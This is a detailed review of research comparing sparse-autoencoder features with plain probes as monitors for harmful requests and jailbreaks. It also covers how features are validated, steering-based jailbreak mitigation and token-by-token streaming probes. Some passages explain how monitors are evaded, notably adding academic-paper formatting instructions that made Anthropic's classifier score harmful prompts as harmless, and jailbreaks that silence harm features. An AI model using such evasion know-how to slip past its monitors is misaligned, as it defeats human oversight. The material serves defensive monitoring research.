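Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs were the problem. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on web text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies, so they might have lacked features specific to conversations. The team fine-tuned the SAEs on real chat exchanges and also trained new ones on them from scratch. Both methods improved the SAE-based probes, especially those using a single feature, but neither matched the plain probe. Plain probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also did slightly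 worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAEs were losing some relevant information.

The researchers made SAE research a lower priority, citing this and several other disappointing results. They were also surprised by how well plain probes did, and expected developers to find many uses for them as monitors that need little compute.

### Scarce, lopsided, noisy and shifted data

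Any single task can be a bad choice, so for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 classification tasks. These ranged from predicting whether a headline ran on the front page to judging whether one statement follows from another. Most of their experiments used Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope dictionaries, and they repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this paper and the DeepMind update, so the two aren't fully independent.

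Kantamneni and colleagues' method avoids the common mistake of trying dozens of SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data, where one will probably win by luck. They imagine a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and then measures its AUROC on separate test data. The researchers did this with five kinds of classifier on raw activations, then added SAE probes to the quiver and repeated the process. Any change in test AUROC shows how much SAE probes help or hurt a practitioner who has to choose a method without seeing the test results.

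With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy fell slightly. That wasn't much of a surprise, since plentiful data leaves little for a helpful bias to do. The researchers then made the training harder:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** one class making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples.
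- **Label noise:** up to half the labels corrupted.
- **Shifted data:** a test set in another language, or with altered names or other changes, for eight tasks.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement under the first three conditions. On shifted data, which is the closest to a new jailbreak, plain logistic regression generalised better. (Corrupted or unrepresentative validation data would mislead the imaginary practitioner, so for noise and shift the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

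One of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", shows how a feature can fail. The dictionary had a feature automatically labeled "mentions of living rooms". Its AUROC was 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Anthropic's classifier had worked well on translated prompts, but it pooled many features and used a different dictionary, so both results can be right.

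### Two studies where features came out ahead

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a much more favorable conclusion about features. They used Gemma 2 models on tasks that included detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in five languages. They summed each feature's values over all tokens, converted each total to on or off, and used the whole dictionary of features as input to a logistic regression.

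The researchers scored the results by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. On the multilingual toxicity task, the full set of features scored 0.85 to 0.90, the last-token probe on raw activations 0.80 to 0.85, and small selections of features 0.75 to 0.80. The full set's F1 fell by 15 to 20% when the classifier was trained on English and tested on another language. Across these transfers, the full set had the highest individual scores but varied a lot, and small selections of features had a better average.

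The winning classifier used tens of thousands of features, with no selection, so the result doesn't test whether a few meaningful features generalise better. Nobody could easily tell why the classifier made a given decision, either. The method it beat also used only one token. Gallifant and colleagues say that they need further work to explain why their results conflict with Kantamneni's.

The other study, from OpenAI, is Tillman and Mossing's *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025). It used a version of ChatGPT-4o and a dictionary of about 512,000 features. The dictionary was trained on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat. The four tasks were detecting harassment and violence in expert-labelled passages, false answers to factual questions, and negative film reviews.

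The comparison also includes "prompted probing", a method that most comparisons leave out. The monitor copies the passage into a new prompt, asks the model a question such as whether the passage contains violence, and fits a plain probe to the activation at the end of the question. The prompt specifies what to look for, so the model's attention can gather the evidence at that position. The drawback is that the model has to process the whole passage again.

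The best method therefore depended on the available compute. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing if a developer can spare the extra compute at inference, since it needed the fewest labelled examples and generalised well. Otherwise, they found max-pooled SAE probes better than plain probes, provided a trained SAE already exists. If neither option is available, a developer can use a plain probe, which improved steadily with more labels. Asking the model for a yes or no, without any probe, was a decent option when labels were scarce.

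To test how well the probes generalised, the researchers trained them on English and tested them on other languages, and trained them on conversations and tested them on single passages. In two of four cases, the SAE probes generalised worse than plain probes with the same accuracy on familiar data. The researchers also mention anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods.

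### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are lined up by which tokens each side could read.

| Comparison | Tokens behind the features | Tokens behind the plain probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | maximum over all | last, or maximum over all | features level or ahead on synthetic prompts, slightly behind on human-written ones in Sonnet |
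| Gallifant and colleagues | sum over all, then on/off | last | features ahead |
| Tillman and Mossing | maximum over all | last | features mostly ahead |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | last | last | features win 2.2% of tasks |
| the same | maximum over all | last | features win 19.6% |
| the same | maximum or last | attention probe or last | features win 8.7% |

The last three rows come from an attempt to explain Anthropic's result. Max-pooling made SAE probes look several times better, but more than half of that gain disappeared when the plain probe could also read the whole prompt. Anthropic had also given its plain probe the whole prompt, but it did so by max-pooling raw activations, which Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly. Tillman and Mossing likewise found that max-pooling in ChatGPT-4o helped with features but made no difference with raw activations. They didn't test an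 attention probe, so the advantage they found for SAEs might not hold against one.

Even a plain probe that uses the right tokens can be badly trained. When Kramár and colleagues ran Kantamneni's tasks with software they had built for larger probes, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814. The earlier logistic regression had reached 0.944, although it was also a linear classifier on the same model. They attributed the gap to learning rates, batch sizes and regularisation tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters, and used the older result as their baseline. If they had used the weaker probe as the baseline, almost any alternative could have seemed like a large improvement.

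The choice of layer may favor plain probes. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because the plain methods did best there. If a concept has one clean feature at layer 12 but is spread over many at layer 20, a plain probe can still combine them all, while a probe limited to 16 features can't. It is unclear how much this affects the comparison.

The dictionary's training also makes a difference. Anthropic's features did better on most of the test sets when the SAE had been trained on more biology data, and they worked better when the classifier's data used the same "Human" and "Assistant" tags as the SAE's training data. Developers make dictionaries sparse so that people can interpret them, but sparsity apparently makes the classifiers worse. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionaries with more active features per token made better probes, while the total number of features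 was relatively unimportant. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, saw a similar pattern in spam detection. A dictionary with about 16,000 features, 408 of them active on a typical token, beat one with 262,000 features and 259 active.

### What a failed probe says about SAEs

The DeepMind update led to an argument between Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. They agreed on the numbers but disagreed about what the numbers were evidence against.

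According to Nanda, researchers had hoped SAEs would break activations down into crisp concepts, with little missing. If they did, harmful intent should have been easy to detect. He said he would have been content if SAE probes had performed almost as well as plain ones. A persistent gap suggested to him that the features didn't include the right concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAE had failed to find it. He called the result "still a knock against SAEs" in either case, because developers care about detecting harmful intent.

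Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might have done worse than a plain probe. In his view, the experiment tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which might be false however good the features are. He also argued that a plain probe isn't really an interpretability method if nobody examines the direction it has learned. The probe's better performance would then show that this task doesn't need interpretability. That would be a problem for the whole field, and little evidence about SAEs in particular.

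Two later experiments are relevant here because they used artificial data, for which the true concepts were known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the best SAE design detected these concepts with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for plain probes trained with labels. Every target was a genuine concept by construction, so the SAEs' errors came from flaws in the SAEs, not from concepts the model lacked.

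In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested SAEs and plain probes on combinations of concepts held out of training. The SAEs did badly. Keeping an SAE's learned directions but replacing its encoder with a slower method that solves for the active features separately on each input didn't help, because many of those directions were substantially wrong. The same method was almost perfect when given the true directions. Plain probes that were perfect in training also failed on the new combinations. Nanda therefore seems right that current dictionaries are part of the problem, but a perfect dictionary did beat a plain probe in these simulations, which Marks had thought might not happen. Language models may not store concepts as tidily as the simulations do.

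Marks proposed what he considers a fairer test, in which a person reads the features and keeps or removes them according to their meaning. He had done this with a classifier that predicts professions from short biographies. Removing features related to gender made the classifier rely less on gender, without any data labelled to isolate gender. He conceded that just deleting gendered words also works well on that task.

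Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar. They used a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. AUROC rose by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three shifted tasks, which was small compared with the accuracy the probes had lost on the shifted data. Pruning also wouldn't fix the living-room probe, because its best and most relevant feature doesn't respond to French.

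By the end of the exchange, Marks and a member of the DeepMind team agreed that SAEs resemble clustering, a way of making partial sense of data, more than a discovery of the model's true concepts. They still disagreed about how often developers will lack data that isolates the problem they face. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value comes from those cases. The case for a plain probe is strong for harmful requests, because developers can usually write or collect examples.

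### Features as a check on training data

Three teams used features to discover that their training data was flawed. This was the most consistent success in these experiments, and it had little to do with accuracy.

In Anthropic's SAE probe, one feature that counted heavily towards "harmless" responded to formatting instructions for academic papers, such as requests for 2,000 words with italic headers. In the synthetic data, these instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts. The team took 300 harmful prompts that both the SAE probe and the plain probe had scored as harmful, and added each of three such instructions separately, making 900 new prompts. Both probes scored almost all of these as harmless. As a control, the team looked for an attack in the same way using the largest weights on raw activations, but the resulting phrases, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", barely worked.

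This is a serious weakness, because anyone could get past the monitor by asking for an abstract and some keywords. The plain probe had the same weakness, but it wasn't visible there. The remedy is better training data, since removing the feature and retraining didn't fix much. Accuracy stayed the same on the human-written prompts and fell on most of the synthetic sets, where the formatting did predict the label.

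DeepMind's team found that one of the best features for separating HarmBench from Alpaca responded to question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions and all the harmful examples were instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before its main experiment. Smith and colleagues note that this cleanup also helped the plain probes, so their comparison somewhat understates what the SAE contributed.

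Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human-written from AI-written text largely by punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They also found a feature for ungrammatical sentences that repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When they asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. On the mislabelled examples, the feature was more accurate than a plain probe trained on the faulty labels.

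They then showed that plain probes could lead to the same discoveries. A researcher can run a trained probe over millions of words of unrelated text and read the passages it scores highest. For the human-or-AI probe, these were mostly punctuation. This method shows only the strongest pattern, so a weaker flaw could stay hidden, whereas an SAE probe lists its features separately. The SAE doesn't have to come from the model being monitored, since the flaw is in the data. A developer could use a public SAE for Gemma to clean a training set, then train a plain probe on another model.

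### Comparisons from 2026

Newer SAEs haven't clearly changed the ranking. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between 2023 and the end of 2024, and the improvement over time was too small to distinguish from noise. Their test has since become part of SAEBench, a standard set of SAE benchmarks, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

*Qwen-Scope* takes the idea of a readable classifier furthest. For each language, it compares 2,000 toxic texts with 2,000 clean ones and selects the features that are active on many more of the toxic texts. The classifier flags a text if any selected feature is active on any token. It has no trained weights of its own, and each flag can be traced to a particular feature and token. In English, it reached an F1 above 0.90 with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and using more than a very small number of features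 added little.

The F1 score in *Qwen-Scope* is impressive for a simple rule, but half of the test texts were toxic. On a test like this, a classifier that catches 90% of toxic texts and flags 10% of clean ones has an F1 of 0.90. If only one text in a hundred were toxic, the same classifier would raise about eleven false alarms for every toxic text it caught. The score also doesn't show whether a plain probe would have done better on the same texts.

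When researchers have compared feature-based classifiers with plain probes, the results have varied by task. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), which studies sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Gemma 2 models, the SAE probe was less accurate than the plain probe but concentrated its weight on a handful of features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence in favor of features. It tested ways to detect when a reward model, which scores answers during another model's training, gives unstable judgements. Detectors using SAE features did far better than all those using raw activations, and changing the classifier didn't close the gap. The task wasn't to detect harmful content, but the result suggests that features can make some patterns much easier to find.

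A plain probe can beat an SAE probe and still not be good enough. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that plain probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. DeepMind's nearly perfect scores came from a test that also included such prompts, so these results evidently depend a lot on which prompts the researchers choose.

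The remaining argument for SAE probes is that people can read them, and that has limits too. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse safety classifiers for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from the WildGuardMix collection. They then changed the presentation of each request, for example by adding irrelevant context or wrapping it in a format. The classifier is linear, so the change in its score before the sigmoid splits exactly into one part per feature:

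change in score = Σᵢ wᵢ Δfᵢ

A feature with a weight of 3 that moves by 0.1 changes the score by 0.3, while a feature with a weight of 0.5 that moves by 4 changes it by 2, so someone who inspected only the largest weights would overlook the feature with the larger effect. Mei and Ma saw this in practice when they compared features of similar weight. In Gemma, those that repeatedly shifted in the same direction when the presentation changed moved the score by 0.240 on average, and the others moved it by 0.022. A developer can't tell from weights and labels alone why such a monitor misses a disguised request, and has to watch how the features behave under the disguise.

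Good accuracy doesn't show that the feature labels are correct either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some components fixed at, or kept close to, random values. On a standard test of classification with a few features, these SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for properly trained ones. Features can evidently support a reasonable classifier even when the SAE has learned little about the model's concepts.

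## Testing whether a feature means what its label says

Suppose an SAE has a feature labelled "instructions for making poison", and a monitor raises an alarm whenever that feature is active. The monitor's designers assume that the feature is active whenever such instructions are present (sensitivity), that it is inactive otherwise (specificity), and that it reflects something the model uses to produce its answer (causal role). Each assumption needs its own test, because a feature can pass one and fail another.

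### Sensitivity

The examples that activate a feature most strongly can't show what it misses, so *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests each feature on new, similar text. GPT-4.1-mini is given 15 passages that activate the feature and writes ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini isn't given the feature's label, because a vague label would lead to vague passages and make the measured sensitivity too low.

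In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million features, 1,347 of the features tested scored very well for interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters, who didn't know where each passage came from, judged 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples. This suggests that the misses were rarely due to unsuitable passages.

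About 94% of the well-labelled features responded to more than half of their test passages, but the test was easier than monitoring. It excluded features that were rarely active or needed a long context, which removed almost four-fifths of the sample. With only ten passages per feature, a feature that responds to all of them could still have a true sensitivity as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence.

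The test also compares a feature only with its own examples. The living-room feature that missed the French phrase could get a perfect score on it if all 15 passages were in English. So a developer also needs labelled harmful requests that are disguised or written in other languages. Choosing a larger dictionary to get more precise features may reduce sensitivity, which fell on average from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

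### Specificity

Specificity is the share of concept-free texts on which the feature does not activate. A fair test needs hard negatives, as it does for probes. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show how to construct them. They study reasoning, but they choose candidate features much as developers choose harm features, by comparing feature values on two sets of text. Step-by-step reasoning is full of words like "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that responded only to those words would rank near the top among the candidates.

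The researchers tested candidate reasoning features by taking text without reasoning and inserting a few of the tokens that most activated each candidate. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45 to 90% of the candidates. For each of the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. No candidate met all of the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

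Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the activation for a piece of reasoning has two parts of about equal length. One is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1 along a single direction. The other varies with the content and spreads over 100 directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. An SAE with an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4 subtracts 0.2 from the strength in every direction and sets any strength below 0.2 to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, but only about 1% of the varying part's squared length remains. This example is heavily simplified, but harmful requests have a similar structure, since their content varies widely while a few words keep recurring.

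The equivalent test for a harm feature would check that it stays inactive when alarming words are inserted into harmless text, and that it still activates when harmful requests are rewritten in bland language.

### Causal role

Researchers test a feature's causal role by steering with it or by ablating it, which removes the feature's contribution and turns the activation h into h − fᵢdᵢ. Either change should affect the relevant behaviour and little else, but *Look Before You Steer* (2026) points out that steering is never perfectly targeted, because pushing the activation along one direction also pushes it along any overlapping directions.

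A convincing result also needs a random control. Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random SAEs classified text nearly as well as trained ones, also tested them on causal editing. SAEs with decoder directions frozen at random values still scored 0.57 to 0.62, so success on such a test doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

Steering is particularly weak evidence that a monitor's features are labeled correctly, because it uses a different half of the SAE. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating. A monitor reads the encoder's output, while steering moves the model's activations along the decoder's direction, and training doesn't force the two to match. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) likewise sorts features by whether they mainly respond to the input or mainly affect the output.

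### An audit with known answers

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real model, so it's hard to tell whether a feature has missed one. The audit *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) therefore starts with a tiny artificial model that compresses 32 known concepts into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the model's activations, including a good one with four features active at a time and a deliberately degraded one with 13 active.

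For each of the 22 concepts, Bal found the feature whose decoder direction was closest to it. An absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 counted as a successful match. Bal then presented the concept alone in 500 examples and recorded how often the matched feature was active. Finally, Bal ablated and steered the feature, scoring each intervention by the change in the intended concept divided by the average change in the others.

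In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) were never active when their concept was present. Bal calls them candidates for acting on noise, since a system relying on them would be responding to something other than the concept. Most of the 17 must have been poor matches to begin with, although the audit's abstract describes them as having passed the 0.90 bar. The audit's detailed results list only one of them as passing, at 0.92, and SAEs with this setting matched only about 11% of the concepts that closely.

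The good SAE had fewer matches that were never active, but they are more worrying: there were two among its 22 matches, both with cosine similarities above 0.9999. Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small using 83 concepts. Only seven had a match, even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven matches was never active. With so few cases, the true share of matches that are never active could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

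The near-perfect matches failed because the matching ignored the sign of the feature's direction. Suppose concept A has the direction (1, 0), concept B has the direction (−1, 0), and the SAE learns one feature for both, with the direction (1, 0). When A is present, the encoder computes 1, so the feature is active. When B is present, the encoder computes −1 and turns it into zero, so the feature is inactive. Matching that ignores the sign still gives the feature a perfect score for B, but a monitor built on that match would never raise an alarm for B.

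The same feature can still produce B if a researcher forces its value to −1, because the decoder then adds (−1, 0), which is B. In a repeat of the audit, five pairs of concepts behaved this way. Steering moved the intended concept 143 to 310 times as much as the others, while ablation did nothing because the feature was already at zero. These features could change the model's behaviour but could not detect the concept, so a developer who ran only the steering test would have approved monitors that never fire.

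Bal recommends using SAE features only to send cases for closer review, in addition to filters that check the model's output. Neither an active feature nor a silent one should trigger an automatic action, and developers should test each feature for its intended use, whether reading or steering. I think the advice is sound, but the 77% figure is weak support for it. The two silent features in the good SAE are better evidence, especially since running the encoder once on a batch of positive examples would have revealed them.

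### A certificate for the reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, a paper from June, test the dictionary as a whole. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and let the later layers run as usual. From the results they derive an upper bound on the original model's average loss when predicting text. In simplified form:

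loss of the original model ≤ loss with reconstructions + reconstruction gap + Δ × uncovered share + sampling margin

The reconstruction gap is the average difference in loss between the two versions of the model. The uncovered share is the fraction of new texts that need a feature absent from an earlier calibration set, and Δ is the width of the range of possible losses. The bound holds with a chosen probability if the model and the SAE are frozen, the test texts are drawn independently from the same source as future text, and the calibration texts are separate from the test texts.

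For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 test texts, the four terms are about 6.2, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.75 bits per token, which add up to a bound of 7.9. The bound counts as informative because it is below 17.0, the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. The model's measured loss was 5.3. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the bound stays above 17.0 even with unlimited test data, so no certificate is possible there with these SAEs.

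A certificate of this kind shows that the reconstructions preserve some of the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that it doesn't cover the meaning or causal role of individual features. It also depends on average loss, which would change by less than 0.002 bits if one text in 10,000 were harmful and the SAE failed completely on it. Jailbreak prompts also aren't random samples of web text, which violates the second assumption. For a monitor, a failed certificate is a reason to be wary of a layer, but a pass provides almost no evidence about a particular harm feature.

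### Reading without changing

In a clinical study from March 2026, *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues found the opposite of what Bal's five pairs showed. They gave 400 patient messages and notes to Qwen2.5 7B. Physicians had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model identified 65 of the hazards (45%) in its written replies, but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

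The researchers then tried to use such internal signals to correct the 79 misses. They trained an SAE, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and clamped the top 20 to their average values in the cases the model had caught. This corrected none of the misses and made none of the 65 correct answers wrong. Doubling the values made no difference. Their most successful method added a single direction, computed from the difference between caught and missed cases. It corrected 19 misses but made four correct answers wrong.

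The study describes this as a gap between what the model knows and what it does, but several details make the gap look larger than it is:

- An AUROC and a detection rate are different measures, so subtracting 45 from 98 doesn't give a meaningful gap.
- The 45% came from searching the replies for keywords. A better search raised it to 73%.
- The probe already had an AUROC of 0.964 at the earliest layer, so the wording of the messages may have been enough to identify most hazards.
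- Hazards made up 66% of the cases physicians had written for the study and 6% of the real messages. A probe that only recognised which set a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

The SAE was weak as well. It was trained on only 62,662 tokens, and an average of 1,455 features were active on each token, which is not sparse. Clamping random features also changed nothing, so the intervention may have been too small to have an effect. The result therefore provides little evidence about what a good SAE could do.

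It does show that a monitor can detect problems accurately without providing a way to fix them. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that flags likely errors for a person to review, which requires no intervention in the model.

### Changing without reading

Other researchers have improved a model's behaviour by shifting SAE features. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduce a method called CC-Delta. It compares the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it, looking only at the tokens of the request itself. Statistical tests pick out the features whose values shift consistently. While the model runs, CC-Delta adds the opposite shift:

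h′ = h + α Σᵢ Δᵢdᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the average amount by which the jailbreak lowers feature i, and α sets the strength. The sum is the same for every token, so a developer can compute it once. CC-Delta then changes the model without running the encoder again or reading any features.

The researchers selected features using five jailbreaks and tested the method on those and eight others. The table shows safety scores out of 100 on the main test, which covered 12 of the 13. For the two steering methods, they chose the strongest setting that lowered scores by no more than ten points on any measure of knowledge, instruction-following or fluency. Plain steering adds an average difference computed on raw activations. The reminder is a short instruction to behave responsibly, added to the prompt.

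| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Plain steering | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 |

CC-Delta clearly beat plain steering on two of the four models at this setting, and its advantage was larger against an adaptive attack that kept rewriting its prompts. But it lowered instruction-following by 7 to 9 points, whereas the reminder barely lowered it and did better on Llama. Raising CC-Delta's safety score to about 99 made the models nearly useless, with fluency between 0 and 20 out of 100.

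The labels played no part in this success, because Assogba and colleagues deliberately ignored them when choosing features. When they later inspected the top 25 features for Llama, the labels did little to explain why those features worked. The highest-ranked feature often responded to text about free speech and freedom of assembly, the second had no discernible pattern, and the third responded to stories about musicians, many of which mentioned dangerous behaviour.

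All 25 features became weaker when the jailbreak was added, and only six were active on any of the jailbroken training prompts. A monitor that relied on the other 19 could detect a plain harmful request but would miss the same request inside any of those jailbreaks. The researchers chose features because their activations shifted, so other harm features may weaken less. These features are useful for changing the model's behaviour, but they would detect jailbreaks very poorly.

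### After retraining

A test result applies to one SAE attached to one version of a model. Retraining the SAE produces a new dictionary, in which feature 4,182 may respond to something unrelated and a concept that had one feature may have three. When Bal repeated the audit with the same SAE settings, different numerical settings in the software led to different weights. The degraded SAE closely matched 18 of the 22 concepts (82%), up from around 11%, and three of those 18 features were never active. One borderline feature gave different results on Windows and Linux.

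Retraining the language model can stop a feature from detecting what its label describes, even if the SAE stays the same, because the encoder's weights and thresholds were fitted to the old activations. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.5 and the encoder's result for a typical harmful request is 0.6. If further training lowers that result to 0.48, the feature no longer activates on the request. Its label and decoder direction haven't changed, so the developer couldn't detect the problem by inspecting the dictionary.

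Bal therefore advises developers to repeat the tests whenever the SAE is retrained, and to tie each SAE to the exact model version and type of data used to validate it. Developers then need to keep a fixed set of harmful requests, disguised versions of those requests, and harmless lookalikes, and rerun the tests on it before each release.

### When correlation is enough

A developer might reply that most of this doesn't matter, because a monitor needs only a feature that reliably correlates with harmful requests. The linear probe in the clinical study is useful in this way.

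The reply is right about causal role, at least for routine monitoring. If a developer has measured a monitor's misses and false alarms on realistic traffic, a steering experiment adds little. A misleading feature label is also acceptable if the monitor sends cases to a reviewer who judges the text itself.

The correlation becomes unreliable when users can change it. An attacker can evade detection by removing whatever the feature responds to, without making the request less harmful. Adding the formatting instructions for academic papers had this effect on Anthropic's bioweapons classifier. A causal link could help if the model were unable to write the harmful answer without the feature, because silencing the feature would then also spoil the answer. Steering can't establish this, so a developer would have to ablate the feature and check whether the model can still give the harmful answer.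 CC-Delta's features would probably fail this test, since jailbreaks silence many of them and often still get an answer.

Correlation is also not enough evidence when someone relies on the label. If a company suspends an account because a "poison instructions" feature was active, the user may be a novelist whose chapter contained words that activate the feature. If the company also treats requests as safe when the feature is inactive, it needs evidence about which harmful requests the feature misses.

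## Scoring each token as the answer is written

A monitor that runs during decoding has to allow or stop the answer after every token, but most training datasets have only one label for a whole exchange. A "harmful" label therefore covers any greeting or disclaimer as well as the dangerous instructions.

### Why a harmless opening drifts towards 0.5

Suppose two users ask the same question about bleach, and both answers open with the same two sentences about cleaning products. One answer then explains how to make a toxic gas, and the other lists the bottles to keep apart. Attention never looks ahead, so the activations for the two openings are identical, but their labels are opposite. If a probe outputs p at some token of the opening, the two exchanges together add this much to the loss:

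−log p − log(1 − p)

The sum is 2.41 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. It is lowest, at 1.39, when p = 0.5, so training moves the score to 0.5 even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues say this is why ordinary training is poorly suited to streaming. If only a quarter of the answers with that opening turned harmful, the score would settle near 0.25 instead.

A score of 0.5 is a reasonable forecast, since half of these answers turn harmful. But a monitor that blocks answers has to detect whether anything harmful has appeared yet, and one false alarm cuts off the rest of a good answer. A threshold below 0.5 would stop both answers at the opening, while a much higher one would miss harmful passages that score only slightly above 0.5.

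### Averaging the scores and reweighting the loss

Anthropic's probe, which later became the first stage of a cascade, computes a raw score for each token:

z_t = w·h_t + b

This is the sum that normally goes into the sigmoid, and here h_t joins the activations of all the layers. A positive score points towards harm. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. The first replaces each score with the average over the latest 16 tokens:

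z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores +8, the average is about −1.4, so a single alarming word doesn't make the passage look harmful.

The second change gives some positions more weight in the loss than others:

loss = Σ_t u_t · CE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t))

u_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

Here y is the label of the exchange, CE is the cross-entropy, and u_t is position t's share of the loss. The shares add up to 1 within each exchange. The temperature τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how unequal they are. A very small τ puts all the weight on the most suspicious position, and a very large τ weights all positions equally.

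In a simplified version of the bleach example, each answer has only two positions, an opening that scores −3 and an ending. In the harmful answer, the ending scores +3, so the opening gets about 0.25% of the weight and the ending gets the rest. In the harmless answer, the ending also scores −3, so each position gets 50%. The opening therefore gets about 200 times as much weight in the harmless answer. Its error is larger in the harmful answer, but with the weights held fixed, the harmless answer still pushes the opening's score down about ten times as strongly as the harmful answer pushes it up.

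The same weights penalize false alarms. If one passage of a harmless answer scored +3, it would receive nearly all the weight and produce a large loss. Weighting by the score's absolute value would undermine this effect, because an opening at −3 would get as much weight as an ending at +3.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The probe with neither change missed the most attacks. Each change helped by itself, and the two together worked best. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked better than averaging over far fewer or far more. A loss based on the highest score so far did worse, even though it seems a better match for a monitor that stops at the first alarm. The reason may be that, with this loss, each training step adjusts the probe through only one position.

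Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) provides an independent comparison of probes trained on the same model and data with different training methods. Weighting all tokens equally gave an average AUROC of 0.923 for individual tokens, while Ant Group's version of Anthropic's method gave 0.948. Ant Group also notes that the weights in Anthropic's method depend on the probe's own scores, which are close to random early in training, so a token that scores high by accident gets too much influence. Keeping the weights nearly equal until the scores have spread out also gave 0.948, so the early noise apparently does little lasting damage to token scores.

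Ant Group's researchers built two of the three test sets in that comparison. In most safety datasets, harmful answers become harmful almost immediately, so a monitor can do well based on the request alone. SingStreamBench, the smaller of the two sets, has 210 hand-checked exchanges, including refusals of harmful requests, answers that begin and end harmlessly, and harmful answers that start with background or a disclaimer. On this set, Anthropic's method raised the token AUROC from 0.918 to 0.953.

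The probe's score on a harmless opening gives some indication of whether the rest of the answer will be harmful. In another experiment in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the researchers took 500 requests whose answers began harmlessly, recorded the score at the end of each opening, and had the model write eight continuations of each. A separate guard model judged about 2% of the continuations harmful in the lowest band of scores and 43% in the highest. The researchers take this as evidence that the probe can anticipate harm. But the model had also read the request, and a harmful request would raise both the score and the chance of a harmful continuation, so the probe may partly be detecting harm in the request.

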